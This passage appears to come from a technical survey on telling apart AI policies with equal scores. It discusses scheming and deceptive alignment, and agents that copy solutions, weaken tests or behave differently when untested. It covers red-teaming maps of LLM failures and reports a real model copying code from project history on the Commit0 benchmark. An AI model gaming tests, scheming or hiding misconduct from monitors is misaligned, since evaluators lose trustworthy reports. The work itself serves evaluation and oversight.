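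Their explanation is arithmetic. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training may well produce that policy. Testing has the same weakness. The SWE-bench scores in the first section had a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a policy that failed an extra 1% of tasks because it had the wrong goal could still tie with one that had the right goal.

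Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on situations with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the return the policy actually gets. A second program searches for levels where this gap is large, which tend to be levels where pursuing the wrong goal greatly reduces the return. In the maze with the corner, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the underlying levels separated the goals. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is rarely available outside such small games. Evaluators could similarly search for situations in which a system does much worse than it could, instead of adding more of the typical ones.

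A language model that aims to give the true answer is easy to confuse with one that aims to give the answer a human grader would give. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that both policies are optimal in training as long as the graders' labels are always correct. They differ only on questions the graders would get wrong, and the graders won't know which questions those are.

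### Scheming

A system might also do well in training because it has other aims. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this *deceptive alignment* and gives the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want the robot to go to corner A, but its aim is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two episodes, the developers change it so that it always goes to A afterwards. They make no changes after the second episode. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there straight away, but if it goes to A twice, it can then go to B three times. If the robot knows all this, its aim of reaching B gives it a reason to go to A during training.

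The argument requires three conditions. The system's aim must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The system must have a roughly accurate model of the objective that training selects for. It must also predict that the threat of modification will eventually end. If any condition fails, the system gains nothing by acting as if it had that objective.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the best-known and fullest statement of the case. It uses *schemer* for a system that performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AI systems. Carlsmith argues that good performance may be a generally useful way to gain power. If so, it would serve a very wide variety of aims, whereas the aims that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Training might therefore arrive at one of the many scheming aims by chance, or push a model towards one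 because that is an easy way to improve its performance. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that is goal-directed, understands its own situation and has gone through standard training on long real-world tasks.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to be less worried. Training might keep changing a schemer's aims even when the schemer performs well, in which case good behaviour wouldn't protect those aims. A schemer also has to work out what will serve its long-term aim and look for opportunities to act on it, and this extra reasoning may reduce its performance. Developers could make that reduction larger, for instance by putting models under more time pressure.

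The main objection is that we can learn little about how likely scheming is from the number of possible scheming aims, because training doesn't choose at random among everything that fits the data. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a parallel argument about a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers on most of the other pairs, so counting functions would lead us to expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do generalise.

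This is a strong reply to the counting argument and makes a figure such as 25% hard to defend on that basis, but it is weaker evidence that scheming won't happen. Success on new addition problems shows that training favours general solutions, but a schemer would also do well on new test problems. The objection also doesn't rule out the possibility that training could actively turn a model into a schemer. The essay's more direct argument against scheming is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. Scheming would require a drastic change of behaviour in response to subtle signs that a test is over.

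A system could also treat tests differently without planning to gain power. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a family of misaligned motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It considers systems with these motives notably safer than classic schemers in many ways. They might still behave worse when they expect no grade, so it matters how often models recognise tests. A later section gives measured rates.

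### What runs reveal about aims

Studying a system's runs, however carefully, cannot uniquely identify what it aims at. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that infinitely many reward functions fit the observed behaviour, even with unlimited data, a known environment and a policy known to be optimal.

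They can be built as follows. Give each state s any number Ψ(s), with 0 for final states. For every action a that the optimal policy takes, set the expected reward to

R(s, a) = Ψ(s) − γ × E[Ψ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. For every other action, set the expected reward lower than this formula would give. The same policy is then optimal for the new reward.

Suppose a robot in a corridor moves from square 1 to square 2 and then to a charger, where the run ends. The simplest explanation is that reaching the charger earns a reward, but a very different reward can produce the same runs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, Ψ(1) = 5 and Ψ(2) = −3, the robot earns 7.7 for its first step and *loses* 3 for reaching the charger. Going straight to the charger is still the best policy if the robot loses 7.6 for moving backwards from square 2 and earns 0.4 for moving backwards in square 1, where it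 just bumps into a wall. Most people would prefer the simpler explanation, probably rightly, but that preference comes from their assumptions and not from the runs.

Recorded runs contain even less information about the reward than a full policy does. Skalse and colleagues show that runs from an optimal policy put almost no constraint on the reward in states the policy never visits, except that it can't be high enough to make leaving the usual path worthwhile. Also, if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, two rewards that are indistinguishable in the original environment can have completely different expected values wherever a new environment responds differently to an action.

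Some kinds of evidence narrow down the possible aims. If a policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of each mistake indicates how much worse that alternative is. Data from several environments can also help. The permeable wall in CoinRun, for example, created a situation in which two candidate aims led to different actions.

Asking a system about its aims is not a reliable way to identify them. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with aligned behaviour, hoping this would have the same effect as inoculation prompting. The model endorsed the idea when asked, and did so more than the original model even under hostile questioning and in debate. But what it said was a poor guide to how learning to hack would affect it. After it learned to hack, its four training runs had misalignment scores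 between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than those of the five hacking runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of all four scoring higher would have been 1 in 126.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* raises a philosophical objection to looking for hidden aims, defending the view that talk of goals is only a way of categorising patterns of behaviour. Even on that view, a finite set of runs leaves open what the system would do in other situations. It is therefore sensible to treat a proposed motive as a prediction, and to test it in situations where a rival motive would lead to different behaviour.

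### Four kinds of difference

A method for comparing policies may be good at finding one kind of difference and useless for another. The rest of this discussion uses four categories:

- A *harmless difference* is a difference of style or route that nobody has reason to object to. One coding agent may write its own throwaway tests where another uses the project's existing ones.
- A *recorded shortcut* is an unwanted route to the score that is visible in the record of tested runs, such as agent B's copying from the project's history.
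- An *untested-input difference* shows only on inputs that the tests did not contain, or contained too rarely. An agent that runs to the right and an agent that looks for the coin differ in this way if every test level has its coin at the right-hand end.
- *Test-dependent behaviour* is conduct that changes when the system takes itself to be under test, as with the version of agent B that copies only when it believes nobody is testing it.

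An evaluator can find a recorded shortcut by reading the existing runs carefully enough. Finding an untested-input difference requires new inputs or a method that examines the model's internal workings. Even many new inputs may not expose test-dependent behaviour if the system recognises them as tests too. The categories can overlap. An agent might take one shortcut openly during tests and save a worse one for when it detects no monitoring, so finding the first would not rule out others.

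## Describing behaviour by chosen features

An evaluator who suspects that two policies with the same score behave differently can measure chosen features of their behaviour. A *behavioural descriptor* is a short list of numbers that records how a policy acted, separately from how well it did. The idea comes from *quality-diversity* research, a branch of optimization that looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one.

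In *Vector Quantized-Elites* (Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025), running a policy with parameters θ gives two separate outputs, a score f(θ) and a descriptor b(θ) of its behaviour. The aim is to find the highest-scoring policy for each possible value of the descriptor. For a robot that has to visit various places, the descriptor might be its coordinates and the score its average speed.

The standard example is a walking robot. For each foot, researchers record the share of time it touches the ground, so a two-legged robot gets two numbers. An ordinary walk might give (0.45, 0.40) for the left and right feet, and a hop on the right foot (0.04, 0.71). Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, call this a simple but effective way to capture a robot's gait. The method doesn't measure speed, so a fast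 hop and a slow hop can have the same two numbers.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

The earliest of these methods, *novelty search*, does not use the score in its original form. It measures how far each new policy's descriptor is from those already found, and gives priority to the most distant policies. This helps when the score is misleading. If a wall stands between a robot and its goal, walking straight ahead improves the score until the robot hits the wall and gets stuck, but searching for new positions will eventually take it round the side.

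*MAP-Elites*, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, uses both the descriptor and the score:

1. Divide the range of possible descriptors into cells.
2. Create some random policies, run them, and put each in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several land in one cell, keep only the one with the highest score.
3. Pick a stored policy at random, copy it and alter the copy slightly.
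4. Run the copy and measure its score and descriptor.
5. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If not, keep whichever of the two policies has the higher score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.

The stored collection is called the *archive*. Suppose the score is the distance in metres that the two-legged robot covers in ten seconds, and we divide each foot's range into thirds. After many repetitions, the archive might look like this (the numbers are invented):

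| | Left foot down less than ⅓ of the time | Left foot down ⅓ to ⅔ | Left foot down more than ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right foot down more than ⅔** | 9.6 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| **Right foot down ⅓ to ⅔** | 8.8 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| **Right foot down less than ⅓** | empty | 8.9 | 9.7 |

A new policy with the descriptor (0.50, 0.58) and a score of 9.2 falls in the middle cell, but it does not replace the policy already there, which scored 10.1. A policy with the descriptor (0.10, 0.20) would be kept even if it covered only two metres, because its cell is empty.

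The policies in the top-left and bottom-right corners have almost the same score, 9.6 and 9.7, but one hops on its right foot and the other on its left. A search for the highest score alone would have kept the ordinary walk in the middle and discarded both. If the robot later damaged its left leg, the hop on the right foot might be the only gait that still worked. Robotics researchers built such archives partly for this reason.

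Two numbers commonly summarise an archive. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain a policy, here 8 out of 9, or 89%. The *QD score* is the sum of the stored scores, here 66.2.

MAP-Elites normally runs each policy only once. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) point out in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* that one lucky run can leave a policy in the wrong cell when the environment is noisy. The usual remedy is to run each policy several times and average the results, but an average can also mislead. A policy that hops on its left foot in half of its runs and on its right foot in the other half has an average descriptor of about (0.37, 0.38). This puts it in the middle cell with ordinary walkers, although it never walks. An evaluator should therefore look at the spread of descriptors across runs as well as their average.

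### Learned descriptors

The features chosen for a hand-made descriptor determine what kind of variety the search can find. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) gives the example of a robot that pushes an object. If the descriptor is the object's final position, the search looks for different final positions but not for different routes to the same one.

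Using all the raw data as the descriptor is rarely practical, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. If we divide each feature into ten parts, two features give 100 cells, but an object's path recorded as 100 numbers gives 10¹⁰⁰.

Grillotti and Cully's method, AURORA, learns a short descriptor from the raw data. In one version, a neural network called an *autoencoder* is trained to compress each run's data into a few numbers, which become the descriptor, and to reconstruct the data from them. AURORA retrains the network at growing intervals on data from the policies in the archive, then recomputes all their descriptors. Grillotti and Cully tested it on a wheeled robot in a maze, a six-legged walking robot, and an arm that pushes a puck. For the first two, the raw data were pictures of 12,288 numbers each. AURORA found collections similar to those from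 hand-made descriptors, and its policies also varied in more features.

AURORA has no fixed grid and stores a policy if its descriptor is far enough from the others. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis object that it needs a lot of tuning and that its unorganised archive can hinder systematic exploration. Their method, Vector Quantized-Elites, also learns the cells. Its network keeps a list of reference points and matches each run to the nearest one, so each reference point acts as a cell.

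Chalumeau and colleagues compared AURORA, which learns its descriptors, with MAP-Elites, which used hand-made ones, on seven simulated tasks. Each method ran for two hours on the same type of processor. AURORA's QD score was 20% to 36% lower on five tasks, 9% higher in a simple maze, and 32% higher on a task where a four-legged robot moves in any direction.

That comparison favours MAP-Elites, as Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge, because they calculated the QD score on a grid of the same hand-made features that MAP-Elites used. Any other kind of variety that AURORA found would not have counted. In a fairer comparison, they changed the robots' gravity, weakened a leg, or moved the target in a maze, and then picked the best stored policy without further training. AURORA did almost as well as MAP-Elites on these tests. However, all of these tasks are about movement, which also accounts for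 most of the variation in the raw data. Learned descriptors may do worse when the important feature varies only a little.

### Descriptors built from visited states

Another general-purpose descriptor can be built from the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. The descriptor needs to include states as well as actions because policies with nearly identical actions can end up in very different states, as the insulin example in the second section showed.

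The descriptor that Kanervisto and colleagues propose uses only the states visited. They pool the states that all the policies visited and fit a set of overlapping clusters to them. For each policy, they then move the centre of each cluster towards the states that this policy visited nearby:

new centre = α × (the policy's own average) + (1 − α) × (common centre), with α = n/(n + r)

Here n is the number of the policy's visits that belong to the cluster, and r controls how much data it takes to move the centre. If r = 16 and n = 48, then α = 0.75, so a centre at 2 moves to 2.75 when the policy's own average is 3. If the policy has no visits in the cluster, the centre doesn't move. The adjusted centres together form the descriptor.

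On five control tasks, this descriptor gave more stable distances between policies than two simpler alternatives when only a few runs were used. Counting visits in a grid also worked, but on a walking task with 24 numbers per state it used up all 64 gigabytes of memory. In a separate novelty search experiment, where a simulated point had to get round a wall, the new descriptor worked about as well as a hand-made one based on the point's final position.

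*Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure* (Feiden and Garcke, 2025) also includes actions in the descriptor. Feiden and Garcke divided the possible combinations of state and action into 501 regions, ran a policy once and recorded the share of steps that fell in each region. They used these shares as the descriptor in a version of MAP-Elites and compared it with other descriptors on four tasks. They also tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a single policy and keeps no archive. The table shows how many of ten trials produced a policy that solved the task.

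| Descriptor | Two-legged walker | Point in a maze | Four-legged robot, trap | Four-legged robot, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited states and actions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Hand-made | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Ten snapshots of the run | 10 | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Learned (AURORA) | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Cells assigned at random | 10 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| None (PPO) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The descriptor based on visits did about as well as the hand-made ones, and nobody had to specify what mattered in each task. But an archive that put policies in random cells also solved two tasks in every trial and a third task in half of them. Much of the benefit must therefore come from keeping many policies, whatever the cells represent. The best evidence for the descriptor itself comes from the task of moving a point through a maze, where the descriptor succeeded in ten trials and random cells succeeded in only two.

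PPO's four successes in the last column appear to have come from a form of cheating, in which the robot jumped over a wall instead of walking round it. When Feiden and Garcke made the walls higher, PPO always got stuck. The score was minus the robot's final distance from the goal. PPO's best policy scored −0.0 and the best policy from the hand-made descriptor scored −0.1. The hand-made descriptor was the robot's final position, which would also have been almost the same for both policies. A descriptor based on visited states could separate them if its regions were fine enough to distinguish a robot in the air from one on the ground.

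### Measuring variety across runs

The methods so far describe single policies or runs. The *Vendi Score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, can measure how many different things one policy does across its runs. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score estimates the effective number of distinct items in any set. For n items, it is 1 if all are identical and n if all are completely dissimilar.

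To calculate it, we put the similarity of each pair, from 0 to 1, in an n-by-n matrix and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Two runs with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. With a similarity of 0, the score would be 2.

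*Beyond Reward Maximization*, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, introduces a *Temporal Vendi Score* that takes the order of events into account. A measure that only counts visits may treat a run through the kitchen and then the hall as identical to a run through the hall and then the kitchen. The paper tests the score in simple environments where the researchers could control how many ways there were to solve a problem. In these environments, the score ranked sets of runs by diversity more reliably than standard measures did. The paper also applies the score to a larger environment with continuous states.

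A variety score leaves out too much for an audit, though. Agents A and B, the invented coding agents from the first section, each pass 50 tasks, and B copies 30 of its solutions. If all honest runs are identical, all copied runs are identical, and the two kinds have a similarity of 0, then A's successful runs have a Vendi Score of 1 and B's have a score of 1.96. But an agent that copied 20 solutions and wrote 30 would also get 1.96, and one that copied all 50 would get 1, just like A. The order of events makes no difference to this, because the score measures how many kinds of run there are, not which kinds.

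### Mapping the failures of language models

Quality-diversity search has a more direct use in *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The model stays fixed and the search varies the prompts. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search maximising only the harmfulness of the response can keep returning variations on one successful kind of attack.

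*Rainbow Teaming*, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses MAP-Elites to sort prompts into cells by type of harm and style of attack. A language model writes variations on stored prompts. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a judge then compares each new prompt with the one in its cell and decides whether to replace the stored prompt. The method also filters out prompts that are too similar to the ones they came from.

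Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, train several specialised attacker models instead of searching for prompts one by one. They report a QD score 25.97% higher and coverage 27.63% higher than those of earlier attacker-training methods. They also warn that prompts can differ in wording, or in a neural network's numerical summary of their meaning, without differing in attack style or type of harm. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell of its map with an attack strategy and a way of encoding the request, which helps defenders group the failures and decide which to fix first.

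*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used a finer map of 25 by 25 cells. The axes were how indirectly a prompt made its request and how much authority the requester claimed. Two judge models rated the harm in each response from 0 to 1, and a cell counted as a failure if its rating exceeded 0.5. After 15,000 rounds of search, 370 of the 394 filled cells were failures for Llama-3-8B, and 146 of 227 were failures for GPT-OSS-20B.

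They found none for GPT-5-Mini, although they filled more cells for it than for either of the other models. That result depends heavily on the threshold, because this model's average rating was 0.47 and its highest was exactly 0.50. The maps give more information than an average rating. Two models could have the same average but fail in different regions, one mainly on indirect requests and the other when someone claims authority.

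These axes describe the prompt, not what the model does in response. *T-MAP* (2026) comes closer to auditing behaviour because it applies MAP-Elites to tool-using agents and guides the search with their recorded runs. It looks for attacks that the agent carries out, which is a stricter test than checking whether the agent refuses. *T-MAP* describes archive coverage as "not a definitive measure of true diversity", so it also compares the attacks' actions, wording and meaning.

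It would also be a mistake to treat high coverage as evidence of safety. Shihab and Afrin (2026) examine this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They tested models that score each step of a written mathematical solution, looking for edits that made a correct answer wrong but raised its score. Their map had 25 cells, for five kinds of edit in five sizes. In one model from the Qwen family, they found 44 exploits that worked by adding plausible but empty checking steps. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, then adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

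m/(k + m) × (u − r)

When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding four steps that average 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.75. When the score was the lowest step score instead, Shihab and Afrin found only one exploit.

Researchers tested what coverage can guarantee on an artificial map of 576 cells, where they knew the worst failure in each cell. They assumed that developers had repaired every cell the search had visited. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was 62% as severe as the worst original one. With all but one cell repaired, it was 15% as severe. Coverage limits how common serious failures can be, but a single unvisited cell can contain the worst failure.

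Shihab and Afrin show what a guarantee about the worst case would require. Suppose severity changes by at most L per unit of distance between attacks, every possible attack lies within distance r of a tested one, and no tested attack has severity above ε after the repair. Then no attack can have severity above ε + L × r. Nobody knows L or r for a language model agent, so the formula can't yet provide such a guarantee in practice.

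### An illustration with a coding agent

A descriptor for a coding agent could use features that a simple program can extract from the recorded runs. As an illustration, take these three:

- the share of the agent's edits that change test files;
- the share of its commands that read or change anything outside the task folder;
- the share of its runs in which it runs the project's tests after its last edit.

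Let agent C be another invented agent with a score of 50%, which gets some of its passes by weakening the tests. The descriptors might be:

| Agent | Score | Edits to test files | Commands outside the folder | Runs with a final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 0% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 0% | 90% |
| C | 50% | 35% | 0% | 90% |

C stands out immediately. This does not prove misconduct, because some tasks legitimately require new tests, but it helps the evaluator decide which runs to read first.

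B copies 30 of its solutions from the project's history, but it has the same descriptor as A because the history is inside the task folder and reading it changes no test file. A fourth feature, the share of runs in which the agent opens later entries in the history, would distinguish the two policies (0% for A and 30% for B), but someone has to think of measuring it.

### When the descriptor misses the misconduct

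The problem with agent B arises whenever honest and dishonest runs have the same distribution of descriptor values. The descriptor then can't distinguish them, however many cells or runs the evaluator uses. The jumping robot is a real example, because its final position was the same as an honest robot's.

Learning the descriptor does not solve the problem, because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps most to reconstruct the data. Suppose each run is summarised by two unrelated numbers. The first is the run's length in steps, with a variance of 100, and the second is 1 if the agent copied the solution and 0 if not. If 30% of runs involve copying, the second number has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The best linear method that keeps only one number will keep the length, because dropping it would add almost 500 times as much squared reconstruction error. If the agent copies in only 1% of runs,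 the variance of the second number falls to about 0.01, so rarer misconduct is even easier to lose. We could rescale the numbers to give copying more weight, but we would already have to know that copying matters.

Evaluators need not commit to one descriptor. *VendiRL* observes that measuring diversity usually requires committing to one notion of it, which leaves many other forms unexplored, so it lets users specify and evaluate different forms. An evaluator who has stored the runs can also compute a hundred features from them with little extra computation. A single grid combining them all would be impractically large, since even ten features with ten divisions each give ten billion cells. Mapping each pair of those ten features separately takes 45 maps with only 4,500 cells in total. Evaluators can also group the runs by overall similarity without choosing features, as the next section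 describes.

Checking more features works well for recorded shortcuts, because it makes it more likely that at least one feature responds to the shortcut. It also produces more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, two identical agents would be expected to show a significant difference on about five of a hundred features. Evaluators can deal with these false alarms by retesting the suspicious features on fresh runs.

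The reply does not help when the tested runs contain no misconduct. If B writes every test solution honestly and would plant a security hole only for one customer, every feature of its test runs can match A's. The evaluator then has to vary the inputs, as in red teaming, and will find the hole only if they happen to try that customer.

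## Grouping recorded runs by similarity

*Trajectory clustering* sorts recorded runs, or single actions within them, into groups by similarity. The evaluator doesn't need to say in advance what misconduct looks like, and can open a few examples from each group and ask whether anything is wrong. Agent B's 30 copied solutions, for instance, might form a group of their own. What the groups look like depends on three choices:

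1. *How to represent a run.* It could be the list of positions a robot passed through, a sequence of action types, or an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. *How to measure the distance* between two runs or actions.
3. *How to form groups.* The *k-means* algorithm fixes the number of groups in advance and puts each item with the nearest group average. Hierarchical clustering keeps merging the two closest groups. Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN look for crowded regions and leave isolated items out of every group.

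Changing only how runs are represented can change the clusters a lot. Remman and Lekkas (*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, 2024) studied a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. They ran the policy from 100 starting states and clustered segments of the runs by the activity of 64 units inside its network. This gave 17 clusters, some of which mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. When they compressed the 64 numbers to 13 before clustering, the same runs gave 42 clusters.

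### Dynamic time warping

Runs often differ in length, so we can't simply compare them step by step. *Dynamic time warping* matches the steps of two runs in order, but allows one step to match several consecutive steps of the other run. The distance is the smallest possible sum of differences between matched steps. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i steps of run x and the first j steps of run y, then

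D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }

Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor with chargers at 3 and −3, and we have four runs:

- Run 1: 0, 1, 2, 3
- Run 2: 0, 0, 1, 2, 3
- Run 3: 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3
- Run 4: 0, −1, −2, −3

Run 2 is run 1 with a pause at the start. A step-by-step comparison of their first four positions gives a difference of 3, but dynamic time warping matches both zeros in run 2 with the single zero in run 1 and gives 0. Run 3, which turns back once, has a distance of 1 from each. Run 4 has a distance of 12 from runs 1 and 2, and 15 from run 3.

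Hierarchical clustering starts with each run in its own group. If we take the distance between two groups to be the average distance between their members, runs 1 and 2 merge at a distance of 0, run 3 joins them at 1, and run 4 joins at 13. The evaluator then chooses a cut-off and undoes every merge above it. A cut-off at 10% of the largest merge distance (1.3) leaves two groups, one for each charger. At 5% (0.65), run 3 forms a third group. If run 4 had gone much further to the left, the largest merge distance would have been greater, and the 5% cut-off would have kept run 3 with runs 1 and 2.

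Ignoring pauses is sometimes a mistake, because it gives a distance of 0 between a run in which a robot stands in a doorway for a thousand steps and one in which it walks straight through.

In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this combination on five simulated control tasks. They trained a "challenger" on recorded runs of the agent they were testing, then searched for starting states from which the challenger scored higher than that agent. The two could have almost the same average score. On Hopper, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, the tested agent averaged 3,162 (±61) and the challenger 3,204 (±32). A two-hour search still found about 1,739 starting states from which the challenger did better.

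He and colleagues then clustered the tested agent's runs from such states and called each cluster a behavioural pattern. The table shows the average number of patterns they found over five repetitions at each of three cut-offs.

| Task | Starting states found | Patterns at 10% | Patterns at 20% | Patterns at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 106 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Mountain Car | 3,752 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
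| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 5,450 | 279 | 131 | 55 |
| One-legged hopping (Hopper) | 1,739 | 1,030 | 94 | 57 |
| Two-legged walking | 1,543 | 1,506 | 1,111 | 445 |

At the 10% cut-off, nearly every run of the two-legged walker counts as its own pattern, so clustering summarises almost nothing. For the hopper, raising the cut-off from 10% to 20% removes nine-tenths of the patterns. A count of an agent's distinct behaviours therefore means little without the cut-off, and counts from different tasks are hard to compare. Mountain Car has few patterns at any cut-off, which He and colleagues attribute to its simple states and small number of possible actions.

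### Grouping runs by the policy behind them

Two runs can look alike although different policies produced them, and one policy can produce very different runs if the environment is random. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore group runs by the policy that probably produced them. Their main method, *PG-Kmeans*, works as follows:

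1. Choose a number of groups and assign the runs to them at random.
2. For each group, train a network to imitate the actions in its runs.
3. Move each run to the group whose network gives its actions the highest probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no run changes group.

The method tries to maximise the total log-probability of the recorded actions,

J = Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where i runs over the recorded runs, t over the steps in each, and π is the network for that run's group. The environment's own probabilities drop out because they are the same for every policy.

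Suppose two policies agree on 19 of 20 steps, but at one fork the first goes left with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. A run that goes left is nine times as likely under the first policy, regardless of how many steps the policies agree on. A distance averaged over all 20 steps might barely reflect this difference.

Wang, Du and Hu (2026), the published version of the paper, proves that the procedure always stops, because each round improves the fit and there are only finitely many ways to divide the runs. In the experiments it stopped within 20 rounds.

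Hu and colleagues scored how well the groups matched the policies that produced the runs, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match). PG-Kmeans scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on four simulated robots. However, those data mixed runs from a moderately skilled policy with runs from an expert, and on two of the robots, grouping the runs by total reward alone scored 0.97 and 0.86.

The other four environments are a better test for policies with identical scores, because the reward was always 0 and so all policies tied. PG-Kmeans scored 1.00 when the policies preferred different balls, and 0.92 when they took differently shaped routes across a grid. It scored 0.12 when the policies differed only near the start, because one network could imitate all of them with little loss.

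The worst result, 0.02, came from a map with two special squares. One policy always visited them, one always avoided them, and one ignored them. On some maps, the policy that avoided the squares and the policy that ignored them took nearly the same route. Inferring aims from runs has this problem more generally, because avoiding something and being indifferent to it look the same whenever it isn't in the way.

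A set of runs may have more than one correct grouping. If one run turns left at a fork, another turns right and a third never reaches the fork, the third could be grouped with either.

The method would also be hard to use on language model agents. Each group would need a language model fine-tuned to imitate it. And if the state is the whole record so far, two runs will rarely share a state after the first few steps, leaving few direct disagreements to learn from. Methods for these agents therefore usually compare the text of the runs.

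### Clustering the steps of a language model agent

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that computes an embedding for every step of every run and can group the steps with k-means. A language model names each cluster from a small sample of its steps, so the system can handle millions of steps with little computation. Dar acknowledges that good settings are hard to find and that long text is hard to cluster, because a step may contain a large block of code unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

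*Divergent Paths* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to the steps of all runs on one task and treats each cluster as a state. Each run then becomes a path through these states, which shows where passing and failing runs separate. Steps that fit no cluster all go into a single outlier state, so a rare act of sabotage would probably be grouped with unusual but harmless steps.

Clustering can also group whole agents. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) takes the median of several features over hundreds of runs for each combination of harness and model, then sorts the combinations into five types. The types differ in features such as run length and how predictably one kind of action follows another. Medians make the types stable, but they hide anything an agent does in fewer than half of its runs. Agent B copies on 30 of 100 tasks, so its median number of copied solutions per run is 0, the same as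 Agent A's.

### Comparing groups of runs with Hodoscope

A list of clusters doesn't tell the evaluator which ones to open first. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, propose starting with whatever one group of runs does more than the others. Their reasoning is that misconduct is often distinctive, because a model that exploits a loophole takes actions that other models don't. The groups can be different models on the same benchmark or one model under different conditions. The tool has six steps:

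1. Split each run into single actions. A language model describes each one in two short lines, covering what the agent did and apparently why, and leaves out the names of files and projects.
2. Compute an embedding of each description, by default a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. Place all the actions on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, by putting a small smooth hill over every action and averaging the hills.
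5. For the group under study, subtract the average density of the other groups.
6. Rank the group's actions for a person to review.

Step 5 uses the formula

Δ(p) = f(p) − (1/(K − 1)) × Σ f′(p)

where p is a point on the map, f is the density of the group under study, K is the number of groups, and the sum runs over the densities f′ of the other groups. If the group under study has a density of 0.30 at some point and two other groups have 0.02 and 0.04, then Δ = 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The map shows such regions in red, and the reviewer can click on any action there to read the original.

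For the ranking, the tool converts Δ into a weight between 0 and 1. The action with the highest weight comes first. After that, the tool repeatedly picks the action with the highest value of

weight × distance to the nearest action already picked

The distance prevents the list from showing twenty examples of one habit before it gets to the next. The reviewer still has to decide whether an action is misconduct.

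### A flaw in Commit0 and two known exploits

The Commit0 benchmark removes most of the code from real software projects, and agents must rewrite it. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it, a cluster of commands that read the project's history stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. That history still contained the original code, and the agent was copying it back.

They reported the flaw. OpenHands, which uses Commit0 in its published ranking of coding models, then began downloading the projects without their earlier history and tested the models again (Neubig, 2026, *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*).

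| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
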